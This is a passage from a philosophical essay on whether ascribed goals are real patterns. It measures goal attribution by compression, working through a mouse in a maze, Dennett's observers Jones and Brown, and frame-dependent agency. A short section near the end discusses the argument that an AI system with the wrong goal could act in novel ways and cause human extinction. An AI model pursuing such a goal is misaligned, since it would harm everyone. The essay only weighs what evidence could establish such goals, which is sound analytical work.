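One reason to doubt the comparison with compression is that decompressing a file returns the original data, while no one can recover each muscle movement from "she will duck". A goal code partly answers this doubt, because its index restores the whole policy. But the policy lists only left and right turns, so the muscle movements have already been left out before the coding starts.

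In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) covers this earlier step with a criterion based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

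A program that converts a video of the mouse into a list of its turns stays the same length however many turns the mouse takes. To interpret a rock as a chess player, we would need a table that assigned a move to each state of the rock, and the table would supply all the chess. When an observer chooses how to interpret a system, the code length should therefore include the interpretation as well as the goal, but goal codes so far have left the interpretation out.

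### Redundant patterns

Dennett's criterion also counts many goals as real at the same time. Suppose the mouse in the long maze misses 100 pieces of cheese, 50 of them at odd-numbered junctions. The goal "count the cheese at odd-numbered junctions" then has a g of about 269 bits. If it takes 10 bits to state, it saves about 250 bits after the cut-off. That makes it a real pattern, although anyone who already knows that the mouse wants cheese in general learns nothing from it.

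The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude such cases in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, which applies real patterns to science as a whole. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Dennett originally aimed to justify talk of beliefs and desires within the scientific picture of the world. Applying real patterns to all of science needs a stricter test, so Ladyman and Ross proposed a non-redundancy principle that accepts only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data in full.

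Their definition doesn't enforce the principle, Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability*. Simplified, it counts a string P as a real pattern if P carries information about some dataset D and no simpler string can reproduce all of D. Suñé and Martínez build a dataset from three random strings of 200 megabytes each, joined end to end and then repeated. Under the definition, the first string is a real pattern, as it should be, but so is the same string with 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise attached, because it still carries information about D and no simpler string can reproduce all of D.

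They replace the definition with a comparison between patterns. Let K(D | P) be the length of the shortest program that prints D when given P. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is a pattern P such that

K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q).

In words, P is simpler than Q, and once we have P, adding Q doesn't help. A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and isn't dispensable. The noisy string fails this test. If we ignore differences of a few bits, the goal about odd-numbered junctions fails too, because "count the cheese" is simpler and makes it superfluous. In a single room, the heater's goal of balancing comfort against fuel is also dispensable, because its threshold is simpler to state and determines everything the heater does.

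The test helps much less in choosing between "the mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse turns towards the cheese". It uses plain Kolmogorov complexity, so the cap on savings under a simplicity baseline applies, and the rule can be at most a constant number of bits more complex than the goal.

Suñé and Martínez also deny that we can identify the real patterns from the first part of the best two-part code. Such a code covers all the regularities in the data together, while scientists usually look for partial ones. Their example is stretches of DNA in which one pair of letters is unusually common. Biologists study these stretches as a pattern, though knowing where they are isn't enough to reconstruct a genome. A goal could be real in the same way without being the model in the shortest code. For example, the mouse might seek cheese but also avoid bright light at a few junctions.

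In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues more radically that if any pattern is real, all are. We can subtract any pattern from a dataset and treat the remainder as noise, so there are endless ways to divide the data into pattern and noise. Scientists use several of these divisions at once. In a single set of sea-level measurements, for example, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local differences from tides and currents. McAllister argues that no available criterion separates the patterns that correspond to something in the world from the rest.

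Counting bits does, in one sense, separate the ways of dividing the mouse's turns into pattern and noise, since most of them leave a remainder that takes as long to describe as the turns did. But it can't show that the divisions that save bits are the ones with causes behind them, which is the correspondence McAllister has in mind. His examples do suggest that the same data can contain several real patterns without this being a defect. An oceanographer can accept both gravity and the tides, and an observer may likewise be able to say that the mouse seeks both cheese and shade.

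### Two observers

Sometimes, though, two different patterns can describe the same data. Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for fewer errors. Brown may say that his pattern is more real. Jones can reply that his own takes less work and earns him just as much money. Dennett sees no need to declare either of them wrong.

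Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a person, Ella. Both interpretations predict her well, but they disagree about particular cases, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting her dinner order. Dennett concludes that two systems of belief attribution could differ substantially, and even predict different actions, with no deeper fact to establish which describes her real beliefs. He still holds that an interpretation is wrong if it survives only through absurd excuses.

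The careless mouse and the picky one are closer to another of Dennett's examples. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do, but they interpret it as running different programs and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says that the question of which program it is really running has no answer. Two goal codes of equal length for the same policy are like this, since each reproduces every turn and they differ only in which turns count as misses.

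Ella's case requires a growing record because her interpreters make different predictions. Suppose she makes 1,000 choices between two options. Jones and Brown make the same prediction for 900 of them and are wrong about 90 of those. They disagree about the other 100, and each is right about 50, so each is wrong 140 times in total. Encoding the choices with either interpretation takes about 584 bits instead of 1,000. If the two interpretations are equally long, the complete codes are also equally long.

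A third observer can do better than both men by using their shared prediction where Jones and Brown agree and guessing evenly where they don't, which takes about 422 + 100 = 522 bits. This saves 62 bits, minus the bits needed to state the second interpretation. With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, she would save about 620 bits, while the second interpretation would take no more bits to state. So in a long enough record, neither of the tied descriptions is the best one available. Both men can improve their odds by noticing when they disagree, even though this example, as Dennett supposes, has no pattern in the victories that would let either man improve his theory. The better description still doesn't show that one of them was right, because it treats Ella as unpredictable wherever they disagree.

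### What a mechanism could settle

A realist will want to look inside Ella's head. Dennett attributes this kind of realism to Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. On this view, a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, and errors obscure it in behaviour. The noisy images fit this description well, since anyone who read the program that printed them would find perfect bars.

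Dennett answers with a second set of images. This time the program scatters black dots most densely around five positions in each row, with no sharp edges. It then repeatedly places a narrow window over part of the image and changes the dots in the window to match the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although no step specified them. He suggests something similar happens with people. Words are discrete, so when people put what is in their heads into words, beliefs look more definite than the processes behind them. Evolution can also produce behaviour that follows sensible rules without any representation of the rules, just as the shape of a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles.

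This shows that a sharp pattern doesn't require a sharp mechanism, though facts about the mechanism might still settle a dispute. Dennett grants that close inspection can distinguish the two sets of images, because the edges in the second are more often slightly out of place. In coding terms, the realist adds facts about the mechanism to the data. If we found a stored list in the mouse's brain of two junctions where it prefers the empty side, the picky goal would shorten the combined description of its brain and turns. Finding a faulty nerve that sometimes reversed a turn would favour the careless-mouse explanation.

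Dennett replies that it can be rational to ignore such differences and keep the simplest description. He concedes that the details would favour Brown in the seconds before Ella acts, but says that someone who attends to them has dropped to the design or physical stance. This is a good reason for Jones to keep using his method, but a weaker reason to say that nothing could decide between the two interpretations, since the observer chose to leave the brain out of the data. Dennett claims only that there need not be a deciding fact, and this still holds, because a mouse might have neither a stored list nor an isolated fault, in which case looking inside it would not break the tie.

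Dennett thinks that goals and beliefs have effects even though they are patterns, because he counts a difference that reliably changes what happens next as a cause. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the difference in crowd size better than its typeface does.

### What depends on the observer

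Formal work on the intentional stance confirms that interpretations are plentiful. McGregor and colleagues describe a system by an environment it "believes" it is in and an event it tries to bring about at least once. They prove that every system is optimal under some such description, though the description may be trivial. They also prove that such a description can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic. As with the degenerate utility function, the availability of an interpretation isn't enough to make a goal real.

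Their framework, unlike goal codes, requires interpretations to stay consistent over time. If a description fits a system now, an updated version of it should fit after the next observation. They show that this works if the attributed beliefs follow Bayes' rule, except that the system has to assume it hasn't yet succeeded, because only the first success counts. If a searcher has already found what it wants without knowing it, nothing it does next matters, so it may as well plan for the case in which it hasn't. This consistency can fail when the system has limited memory.

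Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the observer's role to every part of the idea of an agent. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system doesn't settle, and that these choices together make up a reference frame. For example, we can choose to see a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

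Whether the mouse makes mistakes can depend solely on where we draw the boundary between it and its environment. Suppose its brain signalled all 20 turns towards the cheese, but one leg slipped at random and spoiled two of them. If we draw the boundary around the whole animal, its policy includes two misses and g is 12.28 bits. If we draw it around the brain, the leg becomes part of the environment, the policy is perfect and g is 20 bits.

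Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They themselves note that Dennett's emphasis on usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Description length offers one such principle, provided that it includes the bits needed to specify the frame. The broken thermostat's output is constant, so if the baseline gives constant behaviour short codewords, ascribing a goal to the thermostat saves almost no bits. Once the observer has fixed the boundary, the baseline and the list of possible goals, they cannot choose how many bits a goal saves. Abel and colleagues' argument is also philosophical so far, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

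*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) studies the differences between observers. It describes ascribing agency as a form of compression that people choose for its predictive power in a particular context. One case is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist models it as a network of tubes that each correct their own deviation from a target density and exchange material with their neighbours. A developmental biologist sees parts of the organism pursuing local goals that add up to a larger one. A computer scientist sees an optimisation procedure, and a cognitive scientist would probably deny that there is an agent.

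Hallgren concludes that none of these approaches is simply wrong, because each captures something relevant to its own purposes. That is plausible, but the case study doesn't measure any code lengths, so "compression" is closer to a metaphor here than in a goal code. The approaches also describe different data, so comparing their code lengths wouldn't show which compresses better. The control theorist's equation gives the density of each tube over time, while the computer scientist's analysis concerns how search time changes with the size of the maze.

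### Situations nobody has observed

Someone who has only a record of behaviour, as Jones and Brown do, needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Suppose the cheese lay on the lit side at all 1,000 recorded junctions. "The mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants light" then fit the record equally well, and their codes can be equally short, but they predict opposite turns in a new maze where the cheese is in the dark. Unlike Dennett's tie, this one will be broken by more behaviour, because the complete policy contains a fact that the observer doesn't yet know.

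The gap between the record and the policy matters for one argument about advanced AI. Some people argue that a system with the wrong goal could do things it has never done before and cause human extinction. Suppose having a goal means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. None of the behaviour observed so far involves extinction, so the stance's past success doesn't explain why it should keep succeeding in the situations the argument is about.

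A defender of the definition can also require the predictions to hold in new situations. "The system has this goal" is then a stronger claim, and a record of past behavior isn't enough to establish it. Establishing it also takes evidence about how the system works, what its training tends to produce, or how similar systems have behaved when circumstances changed. Both sides can accept this, but they still disagree about whether such facts are part of what "agent" means or only explain why the intentional stance succeeds.

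Ladyman and Ross required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports calculations about unobserved cases. Suñé and Martínez point out that a big enough table can pass this test, because a list of many inputs and outputs is just one larger input and output. They propose to count only projections that a very short program can perform. That excludes the table, but not "wants cheese" or "wants light", which are both short and both yield predictions for every maze.

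Dennett's remarks about natural selection offer a better reason for choosing between the two predictions. If mice often lived where food lay in the dark, those that followed the light would have tended to starve, so we can expect the survivors to go for the cheese. If food and light always occurred together, selection gives us no reason to prefer either prediction.
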